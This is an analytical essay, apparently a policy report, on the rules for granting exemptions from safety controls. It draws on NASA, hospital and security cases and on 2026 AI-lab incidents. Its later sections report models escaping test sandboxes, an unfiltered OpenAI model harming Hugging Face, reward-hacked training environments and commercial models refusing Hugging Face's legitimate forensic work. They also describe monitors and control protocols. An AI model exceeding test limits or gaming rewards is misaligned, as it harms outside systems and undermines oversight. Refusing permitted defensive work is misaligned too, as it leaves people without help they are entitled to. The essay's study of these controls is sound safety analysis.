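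All these figures come from companies testing their own safeguards against incidents they already understood. For its retrospective review, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour it had seen. The results show that the monitors can now recognise last summer's incidents, but not that they would have done so at the time or will recognise future ones. Anthropic's missed case shows how uneven the performance can be.

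Neither laboratory has given a reason for leaving out live monitoring that is as good as its reason for removing the filters.

### The responders whom the filters stopped

Safety filters hindered the response to the attack by OpenAI's models, which were themselves running without filters. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack. This required showing them the attacker's malicious code and commands, and the commercial models it tried refused. The Record quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the attacker had no usage policy to obey, while "our own forensic work was blocked".

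The team turned instead to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion and reconstruct it in this way by the time the two companies spoke. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after that. The team would have avoided the refusals if Hugging Face had joined earlier.

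Under the earlier model, this was a strong case for an exemption. Delay could do serious harm because an intruder had been inside the company's systems, and the extra hazard was low because the team was studying an attack that had already happened. But a classifier's only input is the request, not who is asking or why. Vetting customers in advance helps only those who expected to need an exemption.

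The refusals did not stop the investigation, because Hugging Face is unusually well placed to run its own models. A hospital or a small software company in the same position might have had no good alternative. The hours it lost because of the filters would not appear in any laboratory's list of incidents, which records what happens when safeguards are off.

The open-weight model also limits what the filters achieved. They delayed a legitimate user, and a criminal could have downloaded the same unfiltered substitute. The filters are still useful because the models they guard are often more capable than the open ones, but refusing an exemption protects the public only to the extent that the applicant can't find a substitute elsewhere.

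## Rules for granting exemptions: approver, expiry and limits

An organisation that cannot do without exemptions can still choose who approves each request, how long an approval lasts, how much to exempt in total, who sees each decision and who bears the consequences if an exemption goes wrong. Two proposals from November 2026 would add rules for AI laboratories. One would let staff do AI research only with models the public can use, and the other would make staff wait before using a new model.

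The table grades the evidence for each rule. "Tested" would mean someone had compared similar organisations with and without the rule, but no rule here meets that standard. "Observed" means organisations use the rule and their records show some of what happened. "Argued" means the case for the rule rests on reasoning or modelling.

| Rule | Cause of clustering it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
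| Independent approver | Approvers share the applicant's deadline | Observed |
| Expiry date | Renewal becomes a habit | Observed, often failing |
| Cap on the number of exemptions | None directly | Argued |
| Cap on total exempt hazard | Large hazards count the same as small ones | Argued, with a close relative observed in nuclear plants |
| Public docket | Outsiders cannot compare decisions | Observed |
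| Personal accountability | Decision-makers bear little of the harm | Observed, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Same models for staff and public | Laboratories exempt themselves | Argued |
| 14-day wait | Staff use a model before its faults are known | Argued, with one company trying it |

### Independent approval

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Safety engineers got their budgets from the programmes they oversaw. One manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own activities independently.

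The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for a separate engineering authority that alone could waive technical standards. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This power matters because a programme can avoid asking for a waiver by calling a problem routine, and over 22 years NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

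In the earlier request model, an approver with the applicant's deadline and share of the harm grants everything worth requesting. An independent approver helps by giving harm more weight. Let w be the weight the approver puts on a unit of harm compared with a unit of delay. The approver grants the exemption when

c > w·k·h

Granting the ordinary request at hazard 50 avoids a delay cost of 15 and adds 45 in expected harm, so the approver refuses it if w is above one third. Granting the emergency request avoids a delay cost of 60 for the same added harm, so the approver grants it if w is below four thirds. An approver with w between those values gets both decisions right, so the approver doesn't have to be perfectly independent. A manager with w = 0.2 would grant both requests, while a reviewer who gets blamed for accidents but never for delays might have w = 2 and would refuse both.

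Many organisations instead send high-risk requests to more senior managers. That helps only if the senior manager is accountable for more of the harm and isn't also accountable for the deadline. The Navy's waivers didn't meet that condition. At UC Merced, the chief information security officer's approval adds more protection than the department head's, because the security officer's work doesn't depend on keeping the old machine. Senior managers do have one advantage, because they can pay for an expensive repair that a junior approver could only postpone.

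The Board's best evidence came from the Navy's submarines. Under the SUBSAFE programme, created after the submarine Thresher was lost in 1963, project managers cannot adjust a safety requirement without approval from both the body responsible for it and the body that checks compliance. The Board found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers. The Navy's separate nuclear reactor programme, which also keeps technical decisions away from project managers, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy's surface fleet had far looser approvals in 2017. But the submarine programmes also have intensive training and some protection from budget pressure, so independent approval can't fully explain their safety record.

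The Board also cited a figure from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a 2.9% probability of failure, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The difference may not be due to independent review, because the two groups also differed in their rockets, customers and budgets. The figures also concern launch checks in general, and waivers are only a part of those.

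NASA put an Independent Technical Authority in its Chief Engineer's office. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, the outside group that monitored NASA's return to flight concluded that the agency had met the intent of the Board's management recommendations, because technical requirements were now outside the shuttle programme's direct control. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to run its own tests and analyses. But in 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that the office developing NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule had given some people both programme duties and technical authority, which exposed their technical judgement to cost and schedule pressure.

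An independent approver is of little use without expertise and a standard to apply. Before the Columbia accident, shuttle safety staff could only approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information. The Board quoted a 1988 review's description of NASA's waiver decisions as "subjective, with little in the way of formal and consistent criteria".

An outside approver for AI laboratories would have the same difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and wants the government to be able to block a model's internal use as well as its release. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he expects contested judgement calls but prefers them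 to letting companies weigh their own risks. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control. Until there are, an independent approver would have the authority to decide on an application but little to check it against.

### Expiry dates and renewals

Under an expiry rule with automatic return, the control comes back on at the end date, and anyone who still needs an exemption has to apply again. If the rule instead allows renewal on request, the exemption expires on paper but the control stays off while people decide what to do. UC Merced's one-year waivers work this second way. The IRS had a yearly limit, but it had little effect because there were no recorded reasons to reconsider.

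The shuttle programme shows that waivers can go unreviewed for years when nobody is required to review them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew had waivers, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without review. The 77% waiver rate is poor evidence of clustering, because many of these parts, such as the heat shield, could not have a backup and so could never meet the rule requiring one. The lack of review is more troubling, because over a thousand decisions about potentially fatal failures rested on evidence at least a decade old.

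Frequent renewal is no cure by itself, as the six consecutive launch waivers before Challenger showed. If reviewers approve each renewal with probability p, an exemption lasts on average

1 ÷ (1 − p) terms

If reviewers renew 90% of one-year waivers each time they expire, a waiver lasts ten years on average. Few of the power grid's exceptions have an end date, yet they end about as fast as one-year waivers would if reviewers renewed 87% of them each year. An expiry date therefore achieves little unless it leads to more refusals or faster repairs than would have happened anyway.

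Short terms can also make clustering worse. If each quarterly renewal requires the same paperwork as a yearly one, the paperwork burden in the request model rises from 1 to 4 a year. With s = 0.2, an exemption is then worth requesting only for activities with a hazard above about 33, compared with 8.3 under yearly renewal, so mostly dangerous exemptions remain. An organisation could avoid this by giving low-hazard exemptions long terms and reviewing only the rest frequently.

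Automatic return is better suited to software settings than to old machines. The biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for eleven months. If the setting that disabled them had reset every 30 days, they would have come back on after one month, or someone would have had to switch them off again and might have noticed who was using the platforms. Automatic return is riskier when restoring the control would stop essential work. A tax agency that disconnected every machine with an expired waiver could lose its filing system in the busiest week of the year, and managers who expect this will ask for a permanent exemption at the start.

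Some exemptions end with an event instead of a date. Anthropic's data retention exemption, for example, ends when a new monitoring system makes it unnecessary, but it sets no deadline for building that system. Adding a final date would prevent delays from extending the exemption indefinitely.

### Caps on number and on hazard

A limit on the number of exemptions is easy to enforce, but residual risk depends on the total hazard of the exempt deployments. In the earlier example of 100 deployments, total residual risk is 59 plus 0.9 times the exempt hazard.

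| Cap | Worst case it allows | Total residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five exemptions | Five with hazard 50 | 284 |
| One exemption | One with hazard 50 | 104 |
| 50 units of exempt hazard | One with hazard 50, or fifty with hazard 1 | 104 |

A cap on the number of exemptions would have to be set at one to guarantee the same ceiling as a cap of 50 hazard units. The approver would then have to refuse 49 harmless requests that would fit under the hazard cap.

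Capping the number of exemptions can even concentrate them further in high-hazard work, because the teams with the most to gain will compete hardest for the few available, and in the request model those are the high-hazard teams. A cap on total hazard makes approvers compare how much each request saves per unit of hazard. The emergency avoids 1.2 in delay costs per unit, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary request at hazard 50, so the emergency takes priority. But two simultaneous emergencies would need 100 units, so the organisation has to keep some of the cap in reserve or let someone independent approve exceeding it for a short time.

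The hazard cap is weak because everyone has a reason to understate the hazard. If five teams each get a hazard of 50 recorded as 10, all five fit under the cap. The true exempt hazard is then 250 and the residual risk is 284, the same as the cap of five exemptions allowed. A team can also report the hazard accurately as 50 and reach 10 by claiming that its compensating control removes 80% of it. That claim may be worth no more than the Navy's mitigation plans, which mostly listed missed training.

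Applicants can also rename the problem. The Columbia board told the Kennedy Space Center and its contractor to stop using "statistically deceptive definitions" such as "processing debris" and go back to the industry's usual term for stray objects that can damage a spacecraft. Applicants can also split a large project into small requests. This gets around a rule that sends only requests above some threshold to an independent approver, but not a cap on the total, since the parts still add up.

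These tricks are harder to use if someone outside the team scores the hazard and a second person rescores a random sample. The organisation should also count the hazard at its full score until it has tested the compensating control. Adding up separate scores can still understate the danger when exemptions make each other more dangerous, as on the IRS platform with 27 waived controls.

Nuclear power plants come closest to using a hazard cap. Before US operators take safety equipment out of service for maintenance, they estimate how much its absence will add to the chance of reactor core damage. Under industry guidance, they should not normally choose an arrangement of equipment that adds more than 1 in 100,000. The limit applies to each arrangement separately rather than to a whole company, and it is workable because engineers have spent decades modelling how reactors fail. Few other organisations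 have comparable estimates.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of an AI company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In its example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. Computing power is easier to measure than hazard because chips and hours can be counted, but someone still has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, and a company under a tight cap would want to call it something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

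### Public dockets

Anyone who wants relief from a US aviation safety rule can petition the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The petition must explain why an exemption would be in the public interest and show that it would either not harm safety or provide at least as much safety as the rule. The FAA normally publishes a summary and invites comments, then places its decision in a public docket.

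The public interest test compares benefits with harms, as the request model does. The safety test is stricter because it requires a compensating control about as good as the original. The emergency at hazard 50 would pass the public interest test, since society gains 14, but fail the safety test, since it adds 45 in expected harm. An organisation that adopts both tests therefore needs a separate route for emergencies.

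Publishing exemption requests and decisions affects approvers as well as applicants, because competitors, pilots and residents can object before a decision and a refused applicant can point to a similar request that succeeded. A public docket also includes refusals, which are missing from most waiver registers and necessary for studying bias in approvals.

Relying on precedent can also be dangerous if each new case is slightly riskier than the last, as with the shuttle's O-rings. Between 2014 and 2016 the FAA granted more than 5,000 exemptions for small commercial drones, and it came to rely on short decisions when a request resembled an earlier one. This was sensible for low-hazard flights under rules written for crewed aircraft, and a new rule in 2016 made most of the exemptions unnecessary. The docket doesn't rank petitions by hazard, so it isn't enough on its own to establish whether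 approvals clustered where risk was highest.

Publishing every exemption in full would be reckless in computer security, because attackers could use a list of unprotected machines to choose targets. An organisation could instead publish the number of exemptions at each level of hazard, along with refusals and end dates. AI laboratories could publish the same information for each safeguard without naming customers.

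The labs seem reluctant to give up control over such information. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the docket loses most of its value if the applicant can edit it, because the entries most likely to disappear are those that would count against the exemption.

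### Personal accountability

An organisation can directly raise s, the share of the harm that decision-makers bear in the request model, by requiring a named person to sign, charging losses to that person's budget or taking exemptions into account in promotions. Courts can raise it through liability. NASA instead required the consent of the people whose safety was at stake, who already bore much of the harm.

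The danger is that people will be held accountable for signing an exemption instead of for the harm. Suppose that signing raises s from 0.2 to 0.4, but s stays at 0.2 for someone who quietly ignores the control. As in the earlier model, nobody then requests an official exemption for the ordinary activity at hazard 50. Ignoring the control saves the team the full 15, because there is no form, and costs it 9, so the team gains 6 by hiding what it does. The register would show one fewer exemption, but the risk would be the same or higher because a hidden exemption has no compensating control.

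To remove that advantage, the expected penalty for hiding an exemption has to exceed 6. If the organisation discovers one hidden exemption in ten, the penalty must be more than 60, which is four times what the team saves. Improving detection is usually less harsh than raising the penalty. If the organisation discovers one in two, a penalty just above 12 is enough.

The evidence on this side effect is suggestive. After the Vanderbilt conviction, nurses' organisations warned that prosecuting mistakes would discourage staff from reporting them. The barcode workarounds in the Dutch hospitals showed that hidden exemptions are common, but those nurses were not hiding them to avoid a new penalty. Nobody appears to have measured workarounds before and after an organisation made its approvers more accountable.

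Liability for whole companies has a different gap, because a company can't pay more than it has. If it can pay at most 10 in the example's units, it bears all of the extra harm from an exemption at hazard 1, about 22% at hazard 50 and about 2% at hazard 500. This share falls as the hazard rises, so liability alone would still leave companies with an incentive to seek exemptions for the riskiest work.

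Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with safety legislation should not protect them. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but calls liability vital but not enough, because the incentives do not line up. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, warns that liability might delay a model's public release without affecting its use inside the company, where it causes no direct harm. The break-in at Hugging Face weakens that claim, since OpenAI's internal test did harm an outside company. But slower harms, such as a flaw that one model passes on to its successor, would be very hard to trace in court.

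### The same models for staff and the public

Public filters and tests don't limit what a laboratory's own staff do with a model before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but works poorly for AI. A powerful model can do damage while only its developer is using it.

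Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, proposes allowing laboratories to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. A laboratory that considered a model too dangerous to release would have to do its research with an older one. Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found that the internal models scored about 5 points higher on average on a capability index. This doesn't show that insiders' use of the better models was more dangerous.

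The proposal addresses self-approval, because a laboratory that wanted to speed up its research with a new model would also have to let its customers, competitors and critics use it, and they might find faults that its staff had missed. *Beware delaying public deployment* made a similar case earlier in 2026 for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. The essay argues that by the time such a model's successor is ready for release, it may be too late to correct a dangerous goal acquired during that research.

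The most serious objection to release is misuse. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it so that researchers can also use it could make a contained danger public. Release also helps competitors, who can use the model to automate their own research or train on its answers. The essay describes this help to competitors as possibly the greatest drawback, but still argues tentatively for release.

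Internal use can also be a form of testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited use by staff, in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. If it had released the model first, its customers would have encountered those failures. This is a good argument for trying a model on low-stakes internal work before release, but a weaker one for immediately using it to build the next model.

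Laboratories could also easily comply with Brinton's rule in name only. A forum post on a related idea, *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, raises the question of how to stop them from offering outsiders a weakened version or charging absurd prices. Filters create the same loophole, because a laboratory could release a model behind strict classifiers while its staff used it without them. Everyone would have the same model, but staff would still be exempt from the safeguards. *Model access for third parties* names safeguards that apply only to outsiders as one cause of the gap between insiders and everyone else. To close the loophole, the rule would have to cover safeguards as well as models, and work that cannot be done behind a filter would need separate permission.

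The rule could even cause rushed releases. If the research team can't start until the public has the model, the research team's deadline also becomes a deadline for the people who decide whether the model is safe to release.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei announced a more modest limit in November 2026. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that a qualified agency could extend.

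A wait removes the advantage of skipping safety work, because finishing the tests early no longer gets the research started sooner. It also gives faults time to appear, though past incidents suggest two weeks is enough only if someone is watching for them. OpenAI's alarm and the UK institute's discovery both came within two weeks, but Anthropic took months to find some of its incidents. The wait would not have prevented any of these incidents, since hacking tests and contractors' conversations are not research into new capabilities.

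Critics consider the 14-day wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six further generations of models and gets 84 days of extra time before a possible catastrophe. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. Lifland is more positive. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These forecasts are uncertain and do not cover how many accidents the wait would prevent.

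In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research computing as about as good as a deployment delay or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the cap's immediate effect with the delay's lasting one.

Outsiders cannot easily check that Anthropic keeps its promise. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could move forbidden work to computers that nobody monitors, so an auditor would need to account for all of the company's computing power. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities, so it has the same temptation to judge in its own favor as an applicant who scores their own hazards.

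annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a stricter version. The laboratory would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, which would start the clock, and could use the model only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at ten days and might grow to 90. In an emergency the auditor could release one named version early, for one incident only, and a standards body would later confirm or revoke the decision. The release should also lapse if that body misses its deadline, or a slow review would turn an emergency exemption into a lasting one.

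## Overrides that leave other protections running

Besides limiting which exemptions it approves, an organisation can design its controls so that each exemption removes less protection. Clustering does much less damage if a doctor who overrides a warning still has to convince a pharmacist, or if a model without filters still runs under a live monitor. Hospitals have tried several such designs, one of them in a randomised trial. AI laboratories adopted others in 2026, so there is little evidence yet of their effect.

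### A randomised trial of a near-hard stop

Patients who take warfarin, an anticoagulant, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned any clinician who prescribed the two together, but some kept doing so, so Brian Strom's team tested an alert that blocked the order. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which the team had published the year before.

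From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to the new alert or to the usual phone call. The alert was nearly a hard stop, but clinicians could get past it in two ways. One was to phone the pharmacy and explain why the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The other was to enter that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, which clinicians did for only seven alerts. Phoning left a second protection in place, because the clinician had to deal with a pharmacist first.

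The alert changed prescribing a great deal. After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The same was true for 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the two groups still differed at the end.

The trial was supposed to last seven months, but the university's ethics board stopped it early because of four patients in the alert group. Two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. A third received the antibiotic three days late, and the fourth, who was critically ill, was not prescribed the antibiotic to prevent an infection. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. Before the trial, the board had been so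 sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

The trial does not show whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers had not reviewed how many patients bled after taking both drugs. We can still estimate a break-even point. Clinicians responded as the researchers wanted about 44 percentage points more often with the alert. If that difference also applied to the 52 patients involved, the alert kept about 23 of them off the combination and disrupted necessary treatment for four. It would then have done net harm only if the average disruption was nearly six times as dangerous as the average combined prescription. This estimate is crude, because each patient accounted for almost four alerts on average and some of the prevented prescriptions may have been justified.

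Blocking an order seems to work better than demanding the doctor's attention. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians in one group had to respond to the alert before continuing, while the control group saw a passive warning. Requiring a response reduced joint prescribing no more than the passive warning did. A click is a much smaller obstacle than a phone call, though the comparison isn't exact because the trials involved different drugs and control groups.

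In the earlier request model, a phone call raises f, the effort of asking. When f is raised for every activity, the requests it screens out are mostly harmless, which is a good reason to reserve hard stops for severe hazards. The Philadelphia alert raised f only for one dangerous combination. But the call is as much trouble for a doctor with a good reason as for one with a poor reason. A quicker route for urgent cases, such as releasing a first dose while the pharmacist reviews the rest of the order, might have avoided some of the delays, but the trial did not test one.

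### Severity tiers and quieter alarms

Prescribing software with severity tiers makes warnings about the most dangerous orders the hardest to override and lets doctors dismiss minor warnings easily. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals. Both checked prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, but only one sorted its warnings by severity. Doctors there accepted 100% of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other hospital, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

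Doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted 100% of the top-level warnings because they could not override them, so that figure is little evidence of their judgement. The middle tier is a fairer test because doctors at both hospitals could override those warnings. They accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. The tiers may not account for the whole gap, since the hospitals may have differed in other ways that affected acceptance.

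Moving a warning to the lowest tier comes close to giving every doctor a permanent waiver from it, so whoever sorts the warnings has a great deal of power. At the specialist hospital whose staff let through nearly all reminders, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* found that drugs prescribed for the wrong condition got through more often because the hospital had downgraded those warnings. The researchers still recommend the lowest tier for low-risk errors, which is reasonable if someone has checked that the risk is low. A hospital should record who downgraded each warning and why, as it would for any other waiver.

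Bedside alarms offer more options, because staff can change the limit, the delay or the sound separately. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes a 56-bed medical intensive care unit that had changed all three. In 2014 the unit turned off the sound for a common type of extra heartbeat but kept the visual alert. In 2016 it lowered the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay from 10 seconds to 15, so that brief dips would not trigger it. The monitor still checked the patient after each change, whereas disabling an alarm removes that protection entirely.

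There is only weak evidence that such changes make staff respond better. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings of heart monitors in a Texas intensive care unit and trained the nurses to use the monitors (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*). Alarms became less frequent, but alarm fatigue did not improve. Fewer alarms may not be enough if most of the remaining ones are false.

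Training had a modest effect in another study. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that the share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses received the manual. A response counted as effective if the nurse identified the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. In more than half of the responses, nurses still silenced, ignored or disabled the alarm, or were slow to answer it. Both studies compared the periods before and after a change, so something else that happened between them could explain part of the results.

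### What recorded reasons are worth

Many hospitals let doctors override an alert freely but require a reason. In Riyadh most of the recorded reasons were useless, but a hospital in Medina got more informative ones. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 6,551 overrides of drug interaction alerts there. In 33% of them doctors said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose.

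Doctors who give those reasons are promising another safeguard in place of the one they override, and it protects the patient only if they follow through. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked this in the Boston-area practices. In 121 of the overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient. Patient records showed monitoring in only 43 of those cases (35.5%).

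This weakens the evidence that most overrides are appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts approved an override if the doctor's stated reason was acceptable and consistent with medical guidelines. Reviewers in the Boston-area study judged 338 of 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. If they had rejected the 78 where promised monitoring did not happen, the share would have been about 52%.

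Recorded reasons also help hospitals repair the alerts. The reasons in Poly and colleagues' paper include an out-of-date medication list, a wrong allergy in the patient's record and software that misread the prescription. A hospital that collects these can correct the record or the rule, so the next doctor doesn't have to override the same bad warning. It could also make the promises harder to break, for example by having the software order the blood test when a doctor chooses "will monitor". That would take less effort than writing an explanation and would leave a record that someone could check.

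### Break-glass access that became routine

Hospitals also use break-glass access for patient records, which lets a doctor open a record without permission in an emergency. A later review of the access log takes the place of approval, so this protection depends on someone reading the log.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*. Staff used emergency access so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered it an exception. Many users gave a preset or uninformative reason for using it. The researchers concluded that nobody could realistically search the logs for misuse, because there were too many entries with too little information in them.

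Routine use of emergency access weakens the protection against every misuse, even if nearly all of it is legitimate, because it lowers the chance that reviewers will investigate any given entry. Suppose reviewers can investigate 100 randomly chosen entries a month. If staff use emergency access 200 times that month, each misuse has a 50% chance of being investigated, but if they use it 10,000 times, the chance is 1%. In the earlier example of a team that gained 6 by hiding an exemption, the penalty needed to deter it would rise from 12 to 600.

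Røstad and Edsberg saw a remedy in the more informative reasons, which revealed ordinary needs that the hospital's access rules did not cover. If a specialist regularly has to read the records of patients referred from another ward, the hospital can grant that access in advance and stop treating it as an emergency. The remaining emergencies would then be few enough to review. Similarly, nurses at Vanderbilt would have had less reason to use the override every day if they could have got a bag of fluids without it.

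Emergency access should also be narrow. Vanderbilt's drug cabinet could have released a sedative from a short list while still requiring a pharmacist's check for a paralysing drug, except when a team needed to insert a breathing tube.

### One exemption for one control

Organisations often lose more protection than they intended because one exemption removes several controls. The University of Texas at Austin adopted a rule against this on 20 November 2026. Anyone who wants to make a university system reachable from the public internet must first get an exception from the security office. That exception does not waive the duty to repair vulnerabilities or any other security requirement, and each further exception needs its own approval.

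The university allows one exception to cover several machines only if the owner identifies every machine and every service it exposes. The owner must update the exception if the machines, services or risks change, so approval for a harmless website doesn't cover a database added later. A pending request doesn't count as permission. Before applying, owners should consider retiring the system, switching off services the public doesn't need, or moving it to a protected network.

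Suppose that two independent controls each remove 90% of the hazard that reaches them. An activity with a hazard of 50 then has a residual risk of 0.5 with both on, 5 with one off and 50 with both off. Exempting the activity from one control adds 4.5 to the risk, while exempting it from both adds 49.5, eleven times as much. The advantage of leaving one control on shrinks if the two tend to miss the same things, because the second then catches less of what gets past the first.

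The setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms broke this rule, because it switched off the biological filters and their log together.

Separating exemptions adds paperwork, since a project that needs three must apply three times. But it makes the approver consider each loss of protection, and the approver can refuse the third request because of the first two. This works only if the approver can see all the exemptions that apply to one system. The IRS platform with 27 waived controls shows that a long series of separate approvals can still leave very little protection. No organisation appears to have published a comparison of incidents before and after it separated its exemptions, so the case for separation rests mainly on reasoning.

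### How much protection a substitute keeps

Sometimes the original control has to come off, and the organisation can only choose what replaces it. In the example of 100 deployments, exempting the ten riskiest raised the total residual risk from 59 to 509. Let g be the share of the control's protection that a substitute keeps. The total is then:

total residual risk = 59 + 450 × (1 − g)

If the substitute keeps half the protection, the total falls from 509 to 284. Revoking five of the ten exemptions would achieve the same reduction, but with the substitute all ten projects can go ahead, so even a mediocre substitute is well worth having. To make up for clustering, a substitute would have to bring the total down to 112, the average when ten exemptions fall at random without substitutes. That would require keeping about 88% of the protection (g ≈ 0.88).

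A substitute protects only when staff use it. Suppose that they apply the half-strength substitute 35.5% of the time, the rate at which the Boston-area clinicians kept their promises to monitor patients. Then g averages about 0.18, and the total is about 429. An approver who assumed that staff would keep every promise would underestimate the total by about 145.

At the University of Texas at Austin, a request for an exemption must include a plan for managing the risk by other means and a date for reviewing progress. If the risk is significant, the request must also include measures of whether the plan is working. An approver could go further and require the substitute to pass a test before anyone removes the original control. That would be practical for a firewall or a monitor, which an engineer can test in an afternoon, but harder for a promise that staff will be more careful.

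### Anthropic's repairs of August 2026

AI laboratories most need substitute protections in hacking tests, which they run without filters. Anthropic admitted in late August 2026 that its hacking tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused the tests and added other protections that work with the filters off.

One protection that can stay on is a classifier that detects signs that a model is trying to leave the test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a cyber filter, it acts only when the model goes beyond the test, so it hardly affects the measurement.

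Anthropic requires verified isolation and live monitoring for outside testing, and it also sets conditions on test design. Testers must state limits as instructions, such as "Do not use the internet," rather than as claims about the environment. They must also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for another way to finish. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

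Verification is more important because laboratories share suppliers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the testing firm Irregular was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A laboratory that relies on a supplier's assurance that a machine is isolated can end up with the same fault as its competitors. Checking the machine's connection directly before each run would catch the fault whatever its origin.

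Another repair deals with unintended exemptions. In August, Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker-than-standard protections. Such controls could have prevented both the contractor gap and the incident with the unmonitored agents. The company had also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

These protections still depend on people taking warnings seriously. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, such as those where a model can earn a reward by cheating. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use too long. The reviewers were in effect overriding alerts, much as doctors do. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

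Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests and found several faulty configurations that models had used, but no harm to outside systems. It has not published results on how the new protections perform in operation.

### OpenAI's monitoring without exceptions

OpenAI changed what happens when nobody resolves a warning. Under the system it described in August, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators follow up on anything unusual. According to SecurityWeek, serious alerts immediately page the security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

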